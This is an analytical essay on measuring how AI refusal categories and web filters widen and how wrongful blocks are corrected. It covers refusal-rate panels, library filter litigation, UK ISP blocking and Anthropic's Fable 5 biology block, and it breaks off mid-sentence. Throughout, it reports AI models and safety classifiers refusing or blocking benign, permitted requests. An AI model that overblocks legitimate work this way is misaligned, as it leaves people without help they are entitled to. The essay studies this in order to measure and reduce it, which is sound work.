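Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, though OpenAI had announced no change. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the rise involved only a handful of them. The August 18 round also had only 2,650 of the usual 3,774 entries, which may have distorted the starting figure. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no similar rise.

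The evidence on abortion is better because the researchers checked it. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for the subject went from 0 to 20 percent. Two pages were responsible, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the model objected to details of procedures and doses. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30 percent about a week later. The researchers then sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

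| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (unrelated) | Never refused | 0 |

"Anti-abortion movements" is the most informative page here. If its chance of refusal had always been 75 percent, it would have avoided refusal in three earlier rounds in a row only about once in 64 times. That points to a real change, as *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* concluded, although nobody had run the pages 100 times before refusals rose.

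The cause is much less clear. Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills that same week, and the researchers suggested a link but called it speculation. The system tracks 52 categories on several models, so some category will often jump in a week when it is also in the news. An internal OpenAI record of what changed and when would be far better evidence than the matching dates.

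### Newer models that refuse less

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put one set of 726 prompts to two generations of models from four companies. Professional testers had written the prompts to provoke harmful answers, and half of them included images. Human raters then recorded whether each model had declined entirely:

| Older model | Ratings recording a refusal | Newer model | Ratings recording a refusal |
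|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | GPT-5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2% | Pixtral Large | 1% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31% | Qwen Omni | 40% |

Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. The change in raters might explain part of Qwen's rise, but it can't plausibly explain GPT's fall from 63 percent to almost nothing.

These prompts were attacks, which the developer may have wanted the model to refuse, so the study shows fewer refusals but not less overblocking. Fewer refusals also don't necessarily mean that the model complied with every attack, because it can answer the safe part of a request or explain why a false claim is wrong. Raters judged 73 percent of GPT-5's answers to be harmless without being refusals, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4o.

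In these panels, growth in refusals appears to be specific to a topic and a version. Claude Opus 4.7 became much stricter on protein design, while the previous update had changed almost nothing. GPT-5 refused fewer Wikipedia pages overall than GPT-4.1, then became stricter on abortion within weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer attacks than Sonnet 3.5. These results don't support a general rule that refusal categories keep widening or that better models steadily fix overblocking, so claims about growth need to specify the topic and the two versions compared.

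### Random variation

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some answers will change even if the developer has changed nothing. GPT-4.1 refused 173 of AI Watchman's pages in some rounds and repeated them in others. DeepSeek did this with only seven pages in English. A change of five pages would be unremarkable for GPT-4.1 but worth investigating for DeepSeek.

Repeating prompts reduces the number of missed refusals. If a model has a 75 percent chance of refusing a prompt, a single run misses the refusal a quarter of the time, while a majority vote over five runs misses it about a tenth of the time. But one round on GPT-5 in AI Watchman cost between $150 and $210, so running every page 100 times would have cost at least $15,000. A sensible compromise, which the researchers used for prompts about abortion, is to run everything once, then repeat the prompts that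 seem to have changed, along with a few that haven't.

A tester should also run one version twice before comparing it with the next. The disagreements between the two runs show how much change happens by chance. In *RefusalBench*, the comparison of Opus 4.5 with 4.6 served much the same purpose, since it produced only six disagreements in 703 pairs.

### Changing judges and instructions

A person or a model has to judge whether each answer is a refusal, and changing the judge can make refusal rates appear to change when the tested model's behavior hasn't. The protein researchers had this problem in a smaller follow-up that gave the models different instructions. Two of their three original judge models were unavailable, so they replaced them. One replacement gave the label "non-responsive" to 58 percent of the answers it judged, although many of those answers were long and technical. With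 no accompanying instructions, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3 percent counting that label as a refusal and 15 percent without it.

Models that act as judges can also consistently err in one direction. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which some models labelled too little text as abusive and others, including GPT-3.5, labelled too much. The research concerned abusive text rather than refusals, but models that judge refusals can have the same problem. A tester who has to change judges should keep the old answers and have the new judge score them too.

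Simple word lists have the same weakness. AI Watchman recognised refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", and GPT-5 worded its refusals so differently that the researchers needed an almost entirely new list. With the old list, they would have missed many refusals and overstated the improvement.

The instructions sent with each prompt must also stay the same. In the protein follow-up, which used 36 of the prompts, Amazon Nova Pro refused almost none under neutral instructions but 86.7 percent under instructions to refuse if in doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly refused more benign prompts when given a statement that the user was a qualified researcher doing approved work, with the rate rising from 41.7 to 61.7 percent. The benign group had only 12 prompts, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the statement clearly didn't reduce refusals.

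### Leaked and outdated prompts

Once a panel is public, developers may train on it, on purpose or by accident. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, warns that leaked test data can make a test useless. Training on leaked harmless prompts would likely teach a model to answer those prompts while still refusing others like them, so overblocking would seem to fall. A leak therefore explains a falling refusal rate better than a rising one. It is also a poor explanation for the Opus 4.7 result because the researchers drew their targets from databases on May 7 and 8, 2026, and tested the models the same month.

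A tester can guard against leaks by publishing half the panel and keeping the other half private. If the refusal rate drops only on the public half, the model has probably learned those specific requests.

Panels also become too easy, as XSTest did. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes OverBench, a system that writes new prompts for each model. It trains a small classifier to predict what the model will refuse, finds the words that contribute most to those predictions, and has another model write harmless prompts that contain them. Prompts that the classifier predicts the model will refuse become seeds for more. The system produced 450,000 prompts for 25 models.

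This process is similar to the loop that can widen a safety classifier, but here it is used to find the classifier's mistakes. It has a similar weakness, because a prompt may drift into something a model should refuse. Pu and colleagues told the model that wrote the prompts to keep them all harmless and checked the results with software and by hand, but they didn't study justified refusals.

Fresh prompts also make versions harder to compare. If a tester writes prompts to provoke the new version and runs both versions on them, the new one will probably do worse because the prompts target its weaknesses. A fairer method is to write an equal number of prompts to provoke each version, combine them, and run both versions on the whole set. Testers should also keep using the old panel. If refusals rise on the new prompts but not on the old ones, either refusals have grown in a subject the old panel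 missed or the new prompts are harder. Running the earlier version on the new prompts will show which.

A panel can detect growth in refusals only on the subjects it covers. The protein prompts would not test Fable 5's limits on developing language models, and neither they nor the Wikipedia pages were designed to test the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI are now adding for cryptography. To measure that change, cryptographers would need to write their panel and run it before the new safeguards take effect, because afterwards they may have no earlier version to compare with.

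## How wrongful blocks are corrected, and how long they last

The size of a harm category depends on what the developer releases as well as on what it adds, so wrongful blocks can pile up even if new mistakes are rare. When their number is steady, it follows a simple rule:

Wrongful blocks in place = new wrongful blocks per month × average months each one lasts

If a vendor makes 100 wrongful blocks a month and each lasts six months, 600 are in place at any time. If each lasts two years, 2,400 are in place, even though the vendor makes mistakes at the same rate.

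### Retesting pages from the library case

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over CIPA in public libraries hired Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student and systems administrator, to find pages that filters blocked by mistake. According to *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman* (2001), he looked for pages that Yahoo's public directory listed under one subject, such as government, but a filter listed under another, such as sex. He then added pages that Google listed as related. By October 2001 he had 6,777 pages that at least one of four filters blocked under its sexual categories.

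In February and March 2002, Edelman updated three of the four filters and retested every page. His subscription to the fourth, SmartFilter, had expired. The last column of the table is calculated by subtraction from the results in *Supplemental Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman* (2002). It counts the pages on his list that each filter had not blocked in 2001 but another filter had.

| Filter | Blocked in 2001 | Still blocked in 2002 | Share still blocked | Newly blocked |
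|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websense | 2,150 | 1,640 | 76% | 61 |
| N2H2 | 4,895 | 2,697 | 55% | 471 |
| SurfControl | 1,942 | 139 | 7% | 637 |

SurfControl unblocked 93 percent of the pages it had blocked and began blocking 637 others. Such a large change in both directions suggests that the company had rebuilt its list instead of correcting it page by page. The total fell from 1,942 to 776, but a tester who counted only the total would have missed that four fifths of those 776 blocks were new.

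Some pages on the list were blocked correctly. Edelman's *Sites Blocked by Internet Filtering Programs* reports that another expert witness, Joe Janes, drew a random sample of 859 pages, and he and his staff judged 473 of them wrongly blocked. The three filters had blocked 465 of those in 2001, and at least one filter still blocked 286 of those 465, or 62 percent, in 2002. The shares for each filter were close to those in the table.

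Edelman had done most of his final tests in mid-September, so the Websense retest came nearly five months later. If Websense kept releasing pages at the same rate, half of its errors would last more than a year. That estimate is rough and may be too optimistic for ordinary websites. The vendors' representatives testified in the lawsuit, which may have prompted the vendors to check pages they would otherwise have ignored. N2H2 had earlier corrected the errors that Haselton published but left others in place.

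Vendors seldom reviewed old entries, so they relied on complaints to find wrongful blocks. But in the trial court's opinion in *American Library Association, Inc., et al. v. United States, et al* (2002), Judge Becker found that vendors generally did not tell website owners about a block. Owners who thought to check could look up their own address.

### Asking a librarian

The trial court struck down the library filter law in May 2002, and the government appealed. Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the law in *United States et al. v. American Library Association, Inc., et al* (2003), though no opinion had a majority. All six relied to some extent on the fact that library users could ask a librarian to unblock a site.

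Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to a library's choice of books. He added that easy unblocking dispelled any concern about mistaken blocks, and that the Constitution did not guarantee access to information "without any risk of embarrassment". Justice Anthony Kennedy's vote depended more directly on unblocking. If librarians would unblock material for adults without significant delay, he wrote, there was "little to this case". Justice Stephen Breyer thought that asking for material to be unblocked was no harder than requesting a book from closed stacks or from another library. Kennedy and Breyer both left room for lawsuits against libraries that made unblocking difficult.

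The dissenters at the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that asking librarians to unblock pages would work. Justice John Paul Stevens argued that people who can't see a blocked page can't tell whether it is worth asking for. He compared the law to keeping much of a library's collection in "unmarked, locked rooms". Justice David Souter pointed out that the law did not require librarians to unblock sites and allowed them to do so only for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes". The government's lawyer had assured the justices that adults would not have to explain themselves, but the Federal Communications Commission had declined to set any rule for unblocking.

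The assurance also covered only adults. In libraries with federally discounted internet access, staff may switch the filter off for an adult but not for a teenager, who can only ask them to unblock particular sites. Even Souter thought a child's awkwardness about asking did not make the law unconstitutional. The ACLU, which had challenged the law, said after the ruling that the unblocking rules for children were unclear.

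The trial judges had heard evidence on whether people ask librarians to turn off a filter. Emmalyn Rood, who had used a public library to read about her sexual identity, testified that as a young teenager she would have been unwilling to ask. Mark Brown, who had researched breast surgery for his mother, said he would have been too embarrassed to ask. Becker also noted that libraries received few requests compared with the number of wrongly blocked sites. That comparison is weaker evidence than the testimony, because a library's users may never have tried to open most of those sites. It would be better to compare requests with the number of wrongful blocks users ran into.

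The public library in Tacoma, Washington, let people ask anonymously for sites to be unblocked, which spared them embarrassment. Staff tried to answer within 24 hours but sometimes took several days, a long wait when many libraries limited people to 30 or 60 minutes online a day. Tacoma's staff also reviewed the filter's logs from time to time and unblocked sites that nobody had asked about.

### Reports to Blocked.org.uk

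The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights in Britain, runs Blocked.org.uk, where anyone can check whether internet providers' filters block a website and ask the providers to unblock it. Killock, Cowburn and colleagues (2019), in *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*, analysed 1,881 requests about roughly 850 sites, made between 2017 and early 2019. In 1,367 cases (73 percent), the block disappeared. Providers rejected 61 requests and left 407 unresolved. Most of the remaining 46 were recent.

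In 2018 providers took eight days on average to reply, ranging from three days at EE to 21 at Vodafone. That average covers only the 139 of the year's 1,072 requests that have a recorded reply. The website started recording replies in August, O2 wrote to users directly, and TalkTalk and Plusnet sent no replies through the site. By March 2019, 27 percent of the 2018 requests were still unresolved after at least two months. The researchers judged that just over half of these concerned sites outside the provider's own blocking policy.

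They also searched their database of blocked sites for keywords, which gives a second count to compare with the requests:

| Kind of site | Reported | Unblocked after a report | Found by search | Still blocked in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling and mental health | 122 | 98 (80%) | 112 | 77 (69%) |
| Charities | 68 | 55 (81%) | 98 | 17 (17%) |
| LGBTQ+ | 40 | 27 (68%) | 114 | 39 (34%) |
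| Weddings | 44 | 40 (91%) | 4,506 | 1,718 (38%) |
| VPNs | 12 | 2 (17%) | 404 | 345 (85%) |

VPNs encrypt and reroute internet traffic, so people can use them to get around a filter. Researchers checked the first three rows of search results by hand but removed only obvious errors from the last two. Open Rights Group opposes these filters, its partner in the study reviews VPNs, and its own staff decided which blocks broke a provider's policy. It has also made mistakes, and admitted in *Getting filter categories right* that it had tested TalkTalk's filter with three extra categories switched on.

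Reporting a blocked site usually worked when the filter had mislabelled it, but rarely when the provider meant to block the subject. Providers unblocked only 8 of 36 reported sites that were about alcohol but did not sell it, such as pub websites. Complaints can therefore correct individual labels without narrowing an overly broad category. Even successful complaints did not always get a careful review. One supplier unblocked The Suicide Project, where people write about suicidal feelings, by relabelling it "Leisure & Recreation".

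Far more wedding sites came off the blocklists than anyone had reported. Killock and colleagues did not know how suppliers had corrected the wrongful blocks. Some of the sites may have closed, since up to a fifth of the addresses on such lists no longer worked.

### Why complaints undercount

In 2015 a British government working group on overblocking noted that no website owner had reported a problem through its official email address. The searches later found about 100 blocked wedding sites for every one that someone had reported to Blocked.org.uk. Few complaints are therefore poor evidence of few mistakes. People have to get through several steps before they complain:

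Complaints = wrongful blocks × share noticed × share recognised as wrong × share reported

Suppose people notice half of all wrongful blocks and recognise half of those as mistakes. If they report 4 percent of the mistakes they recognise on wedding sites but only 0.4 percent on sexual health sites, there will be one complaint for every 100 wrongful blocks of wedding sites and one for every 1,000 of sexual health sites. Ten complaints about each subject would represent 1,000 wrongful blocks of wedding sites and 10,000 of sexual health sites. A vendor that ranked problems by number of complaints would rank these two equally.

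Blocks have become harder to notice. When a website uses an encrypted connection, as most now do, a provider's filter can stop the page but can't show a notice in its place. The page fails to load, and the visitor may think the site is broken. Many small businesses told the Open Rights Group they had discovered a block by accident.

Willingness to complain also depends on what a person has to lose. Of the 199 people who told Blocked.org.uk how they were connected to a site, 151 owned it, 15 maintained it and only 33 used it. About two thirds of the owners ran a business. Most people who sent requests did not state their connection, so the true proportions are uncertain. Still, a shop owner has a financial reason to complain and need not reveal anything private, while a teenager looking for advice on sexuality has no such reason and might have to reveal something private.

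AI systems have some of the same problems. Fable 5 notifies users when it switches to a weaker model, so they can at least notice the block. They may still not know whether their question broke a rule, and reporting the block draws attention to the question, which may include a diagnosis. Chatbot users also have no equivalent of the owner of a wrongly blocked website, who loses every visitor and may complain on behalf of them all.

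### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic's update to Fable 5 unblocked a large part of a category at once, so users did not have to appeal each block. The launch version had blocked almost all biology. Anthropic said its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. It also feared that skilled attackers would disguise dangerous work as ordinary research such as vaccine development, which can require growing the germ the vaccine targets. It cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

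Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for benign biology and retrained it. It announced the result on August 7, 59 days after launch. The model had been offline for 19 of those days, so the broad block had affected users for about 40 days.

The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them study biology, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the safety margin, though narrower, still blocked some harmless requests.

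Because the 85 percent includes justified fallbacks, wrongful ones may have fallen by more or less than that. Suppose there had been 1,000 fallbacks before the update, divided as follows. The numbers are invented, but the total falls by 85 percent:

| Request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 10 |
| Legitimate dual-use research | 120 | 120 |
| Plainly harmless | 870 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 |

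Under Anthropic's rules, which deliberately cover dual-use research, wrongful blocks fall from 870 to 20, or by 98 percent. If blocks on legitimate researchers also count as wrongful, they fall from 990 to 140, or by 86 percent. A toxicologist whose dual-use research is blocked would notice no change, because the rules still cover it. Part of a real drop in blocks could also come from the new classifier missing harmful requests. Anthropic checked for this but gave no rate.

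A reasonable objection to starting broad draws on Killock and colleagues' work on children's filters. They accepted that precaution might justify some overblocking, but thought it much harder to defend when a filter does little to prevent the harm. By that test, Anthropic's case for blocking virology is fairly good if Fable 5 offers help that attackers can't find elsewhere, but its case for blocking questions about lab results is poor, because older models can answer them and the answers are no use for making a weapon.

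Anthropic replies that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone, but the company chose the launch date and could have written the detailed exemptions first. Most people who gained from the earlier launch did not have their questions blocked. Starting with a broad block is easier to defend if the developer narrows it quickly, as Anthropic did for everyday biology, but users had to trust Anthropic to do so.

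### Four ways to release wrongful blocks

Appeals help people who know about a block and are willing to contest it. British mobile networks follow standards set by the British Board of Film Classification. Website owners can appeal to the board, which aims to decide within five working days, but few do. The home broadband providers in the study offered no appeal beyond their filter supplier. The board has repeatedly told mobile networks to unblock commercial VPNs, but the networks unblock only the site that appealed and keep blocking similar ones. An appeal about a single chatbot conversation would achieve even less unless the developer also changed the rule or the training data, because the user may never ask the same question again.

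Exemption lists can prevent wrongful blocks before anyone complains, if the filter recognises what is exempt. N2H2 let customers exempt pages that also had labels such as "Medical" or "Education". Edelman switched these exemptions on in his 2001 tests, but N2H2 still blocked 4,961 of his 6,777 pages, more than twice as many as any other filter. One likely reason is that few pages had a second label; for example, N2H2 had labelled only 2.9 percent of its "Sex" sites as "Medical" too. Killock and colleagues proposed a simpler exemption for web addresses reserved for British schools, universities, health services and government. AI developers have no equivalent, because anyone can describe a request as homework. They have to define exemptions by content, as Anthropic did, and check that attackers can't exploit them.

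An expiry date would make a block lapse unless someone renewed it. This would suit web addresses that change hands, which users suspected had happened in eight of the reports to Blocked.org.uk. It would also limit how long a mistake could last without another decision. The risks are that harmful sites reappear when reviewers fall behind, or that reviewers renew everything without looking. An AI developer could put an expiry date on the safety margin around its rule against helping with biological weapons, though letting the rule itself lapse automatically would be reckless. The developer would explain its reasons if it extended the date. Biologists could then plan around the date, and outsiders could see whether a temporary block was becoming permanent.

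Scheduled review is the best way to find mistakes that nobody reports, but it takes staff time. The Open Rights Group's database contained about 760,000 blocked sites. At one minute each, checking them all would take about 12,700 hours, or a year's work for seven people. A random sample would take far less time, and reviewers could sample more heavily from subjects people are reluctant to complain about. For AI systems, the main drawback may be the loss of privacy, because reviewers would have to read what users asked. Developers could reduce this problem by removing names and other identifying details first, or by asking users for permission, though people with the most sensitive questions would probably be the least likely to agree.

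## Measures of category growth, worked through on one example

A developer can lift wrongful blocks one at a time and still end up with a wider refusal category if each new version of its safeguard adds more wrongful blocks than reviewers remove. Eight measures can help show whether this has happened. A tester needs several of them, because any single measure can look good while a category widens, or look bad when a wider block is justified.

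An invented example shows how they work. A tester has a fixed panel of 1,000 requests about biology and health. Experts have labelled 600 of them benign, 250 borderline and 150 harmful, and the tester puts the whole panel to two versions of a safeguard:

| Label | Requests | Blocked by version 1 | Blocked by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 600 | 12 (2%) | 48 (8%) |
| Borderline | 250 | 100 (40%) | 150 (60%) |
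| Harmful | 150 | 140 (93.3%) | 143 (95.3%) |
| All | 1,000 | 252 (25.2%) | 341 (34.1%) |

### Newly blocked and newly released requests

The simplest measure of growth is a subtraction:

Net growth = requests newly blocked − requests newly released

The totals above don't show how many requests changed in each direction, so the tester compares the two versions' answers one by one:

| Label | Newly blocked | Newly released | Net growth |
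|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Borderline | 62 | 12 | 50 |
| Harmful | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The category grew by a net 89 requests, but that total combines harmful prompts that are now refused with harmless ones that are now refused by mistake. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) separates the two, calling the harmful prompts "newly refused" and the harmless ones "newly over-refused".

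McNemar's test helps show which of these changes could be due to chance. The corrected formula in *BanglaShield* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for Bangla, gives (36 − 1)² ÷ 44, or about 28, for the benign requests, far above the usual cut-off of 3.84. For the harmful requests, it gives (3 − 1)² ÷ 7, or about 0.6. The tester can therefore be confident that version 2 blocks more benign requests, but has no good evidence that it blocks more harmful ones.

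Net growth is unreliable when a model's answers vary by chance. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in real conversations, found one prompt that appeared word for word in ten conversations. The model refused it nine times and complied once. If two versions of a model each refused such a prompt 90 percent of the time, a tester who ran each version once would record a change 18 percent of the time, even though the refusal rate was the same.

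Rewording a request can also change whether a model refuses it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) used about 10,000 prompts, made by rewording each of 2,000 originals five ways. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, each refused about 4.7 percent of the prompts. By the paper's measure, 41 percent of Mistral's refusals seriously conflicted with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4 percent of Qwen's. A panel with one wording per request would miss this difference. A better panel includes several wordings of each request, and the tester counts a request as newly blocked only if most of its wordings are newly blocked.

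### The price of each extra harmful request stopped

The next measure compares what the new version costs with what it gains:

Price = extra acceptable requests blocked ÷ extra harmful requests blocked

On the panel, version 2 blocks 36 more benign requests and three more harmful ones, which is 12 extra benign requests blocked for each extra harmful one. The JAMA study's results for stricter web filters gave the same kind of ratio, in extra health pages blocked for each extra pornographic page blocked.

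A panel contains far more harmful requests than real traffic does. To estimate the price in use, the tester needs the base rate, p, and the change in each block rate:

Price in traffic = ((1 − p) × rise in the benign block rate) ÷ (p × rise in the harmful block rate)

If we leave out borderline requests and assume that 0.1 percent of a million real requests are harmful, version 2 blocks an additional 6 percent of the 999,000 benign requests, or 59,940, and an additional 2 percent of the 1,000 harmful ones, or 20. That is about 3,000 more benign requests blocked for each additional harmful one.

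That figure could be much too high. It is based on the assumption that the safeguard blocks ordinary requests as often as the benign requests in the panel, which the tester probably chose because they were close to the category. If only one in 100 real benign requests resembles those in the panel, and the safeguard never blocks the rest, the figure falls to about 30.

This ratio could also be too low, because the gain of three harmful requests may be chance. A standard calculation gives a range for the true change in the harmful block rate, from a fall of 1.4 percentage points to a rise of 5.4. At the top of that range, version 2 would block about 1,100 more benign requests in traffic for each additional harmful request it blocked. At the bottom, it would block more benign requests and fewer harmful ones, so the ratio would be meaningless. Estimating the ratio reliably requires many more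 than 150 harmful requests.

Some of a classifier's extra catches may be requests that the model behind it would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four safety classifiers on requests from eight groups of harm. Taken together, the classifiers were 1.13 to 1.88 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered, depending on the group. If the model would have refused half of the 20 extra harmful requests anyway, the classifier prevented only ten harmful answers, and the number of benign requests blocked for each harmful answer prevented doubles to about 6,000. The tester should also leave out any benign requests that the model would have refused without the classifier.

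The number of harmless requests refused for each harmful answer prevented tends to rise as models improve, because fewer harmful answers remain to prevent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, tested what happens when a user attaches a blank image to a request. One open model complied with only 2 percent of plain harmful requests without the image, so attaching it could prevent at most two harmful answers in 100. But the image raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts on sensitive subjects by 29 percentage points. On a panel with equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, the model would refuse at least 14.5 more harmless prompts for each harmful answer prevented.

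### What Youden's J adds

Youden's J (the harmful block rate minus the benign block rate) falls by 0.04, from 0.933 − 0.020 = 0.913 to 0.953 − 0.080 = 0.873. Version 2 therefore separates harmful requests from benign ones slightly less well.

Unlike the price, J doesn't depend on the base rate (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025, *Balanced Accuracy*), so a tester can calculate it without knowing how common harmful requests are. J also stays stable when the harmful block rate barely moves, whereas the price can become huge or negative.

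The drawback of J is that it weights a percentage point of each error equally. It would also fall by 0.04 if the benign block rate stayed the same and the safeguard missed another 4 percent of the harmful requests. In the million real requests, 4 percent of the harmful ones is 40 requests, while 4 percent of the benign ones is nearly 40,000. Testers should always publish both block rates next to J. In the comparison of Claude Opus versions, J was easy to interpret only because the dual-use refusal rate stayed at 100 percent.

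### When a price of 3,000 is acceptable

A count of 3,000 wrongful blocks for each correct one doesn't measure how bad each error is, so it can't show on its own whether the trade is as absurd as it sounds. If a wrongful block wastes five minutes, 3,000 of them waste 250 hours, which few people would accept to stop one rude joke.

Many people would accept 250 lost hours to stop one request for help with a biological weapon, even if most such requests would come to nothing. Suppose one in 100,000 of them would lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Stopping one request then prevents a hundredth of a death on average, so 25,000 hours, or about 12 working years, are lost for each life saved. That may well be worthwhile. Anthropic considers this harm grave enough for an absolute rule in its constitution for Claude, under which the model should never give significant help with a bioweapons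 attack. A classifier that enforces an absolute rule will still block some legitimate requests, because it can't always identify which requests the rule covers.

The developer should have to show that the facts support this defence of version 2. The 20 extra requests must be about weapons, the attacker must be unable to get the answer elsewhere, and the model must have been going to answer if the requests weren't blocked. Blocking the benign requests must also do little harm. Five minutes is a fair guess for the time lost by a student with a homework question, but wrongly blocking vaccine research could also lead to deaths.

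The developer also needs to compare version 2 with other ways of stopping the same requests. Blocking 3,000 legitimate requests might be acceptable if the only choice were between the two versions, but hard to justify if a month's work on the training data would reduce that number to 300.

### Blocks that fit the original definition

The measures so far treat the labels as given. This one goes back to what the category was written to stop:

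Share within the definition = blocks that fit the original written definition ÷ all blocks

In the example, all 150 harmful requests fit the original definition. Experts reread the 250 borderline requests and decide that 90 of them fit it too. Version 1 blocks 70 of those 90, and version 2 blocks 78. Counting the harmful requests as well, the share of blocked requests that fit the definition falls from 210 of 252 (83 percent) in version 1 to 221 of 341 (65 percent) in version 2.

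The newly blocked requests are more informative than the totals. Of the 107 requests that version 2 newly blocks, 15 (14 percent) fit the original definition, so most of the growth is outside the harm the developer wrote the category to cover.

Like the wrongful share of blocks, this measure depends heavily on the base rate. In the million real requests, excluding borderline ones, only 4.5 percent of version 1's blocks and 1.2 percent of version 2's would fit the definition. EFF's figure of 1 to 3 percent for school filters was this kind of measure. A tester should compare versions on the same requests rather than draw strong conclusions from a single version's share.

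The measure also assumes that the original definition was right. If the developer has since learned of a new danger, a block outside that definition may be sensible. The developer should then publish the new definition and the reasons for it, and the tester can report the share under both definitions.

### New blocks per seed

When a developer expands a category from flagged examples, the tester can ask how many acceptable requests each example costs:

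New blocks per seed = acceptable requests newly blocked ÷ seeds added

If the developer added eight seeds between the versions, the 40 newly blocked benign requests come to five per seed. This figure applies only to this panel, because a panel twice the size would give about ten.

An average can hide one seed that causes most of the new blocks. Seven of the eight seeds might account for one new block each and the last for 33. To find out, the developer would have to retrain the classifier without each seed in turn and count the blocks that disappear. This also helps to separate the seeds' effect from other changes made at the same time, such as a lower threshold. It can still miss the effect of overlapping seeds, because removing one may change nothing if the classifier learns the same pattern from another.

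### One group's topics compared with similar ones

An overall overblocking rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. To check, the tester picks topics that matter to the group and similar topics that don't:

Group ratio = overblocking rate for the group's topics ÷ overblocking rate for matched topics

The example panel's 600 benign requests include 60 about sexual health and 60 about dental health, with similar wording and difficulty:

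| Benign requests | Number | Blocked by version 1 | Blocked by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual health | 60 | 2 | 15 |
| Dental health | 60 | 2 | 5 |
| Everything else | 480 | 8 | 28 |

The ratio rises from 1 to 3, and version 2 blocks a quarter of the sexual health questions. The overall rate of 8 percent doesn't show this. With so few requests, though, the true ratio for version 2 could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 7.7, and version 1's ratio is based on two blocks in each group, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

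The ratio can't be calculated if the matched topics have no blocks, because that would mean dividing by zero. It also stays the same if overblocking doubles for both groups, so testers should report the two rates with it. The ratio also depends on which matched topics they choose. Overblocking on sexual health would look much worse compared with gardening than with drug interactions.

Automated monitoring can also miss a change in one category if it tracks only an overall measure. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared later online comments with earlier ones, using one monitor for the text as a whole and others for particular risks. The overall monitor reached 0.0775, well below its alarm threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking people's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, more than six times the threshold for that risk, and the classifier missed more toxic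 comments than it had among the earlier ones.

The researchers had set the overall monitor's alarm level very high. When they switched to a collection of posts that people had written to be hard to classify, the monitor reached 0.2796 without raising an alarm. A lower level might have caught both changes, but even a sensitive overall monitor wouldn't have shown which group was affected.

None of the monitors measured overblocking, meaning acceptable comments that the classifier wrongly flagged. After an alarm, Xin and colleagues retrained the classifier on 800 examples, a quarter of them meant to be acceptable comments that it was likely to flag. On the hard posts, the retrained classifier caught 85 percent of the hateful ones, up from 71 percent. The published accuracy figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 71 percent of the acceptable ones, up from 63 percent. More than half of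 these posts were hateful, so the retrained classifier wrongly flagged less than one extra acceptable post for each extra hateful post it caught. If one post in 1,000 were hateful, the same change in rates would mean roughly 500 extra acceptable posts flagged for each extra hateful post caught.

The affected group can also be people who use a product in a particular way. When Zhang and colleagues attached a blank image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused 2 percent of neutral requests, but its refusal rate for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects rose from 12 to 63 percent. A developer who monitored only neutral requests would have seen no change. The researchers' first sample of sensitive prompts was also too narrow, covering only two of the collection's ten subjects, so they ran the test again with 30 prompts from each subject.

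### Separating new rules from new requests

A developer may publish only the share of all traffic that it blocks. That share can rise because the safeguard changed (a rule effect) or because people began asking different things (a mix effect).

Computer scientists make a similar distinction when they study classifiers that go out of date. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), a study of comments on a German newspaper's website, describes "real" concept drift as a change in what moderators consider abusive, for example because new rules on hate speech come into force, and "virtual" drift as a change in the comments while the standard stays the same. The study's classifiers did much worse on comments from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many new words came into use.

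A rule effect is closest to real drift, though it also includes changes to the classifier or its threshold that don't reflect any change in moderators' standards. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls this kind of change "criterion drift", where the system's criterion changes while the data stay the same. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, notes that the data and the standard often change together, so a tester needs a way to work out how much of the total change comes from each.

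The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published one in 1955, to find out how much of the difference between two populations' death rates was due to their ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formulas. Applied to blocks, they are:

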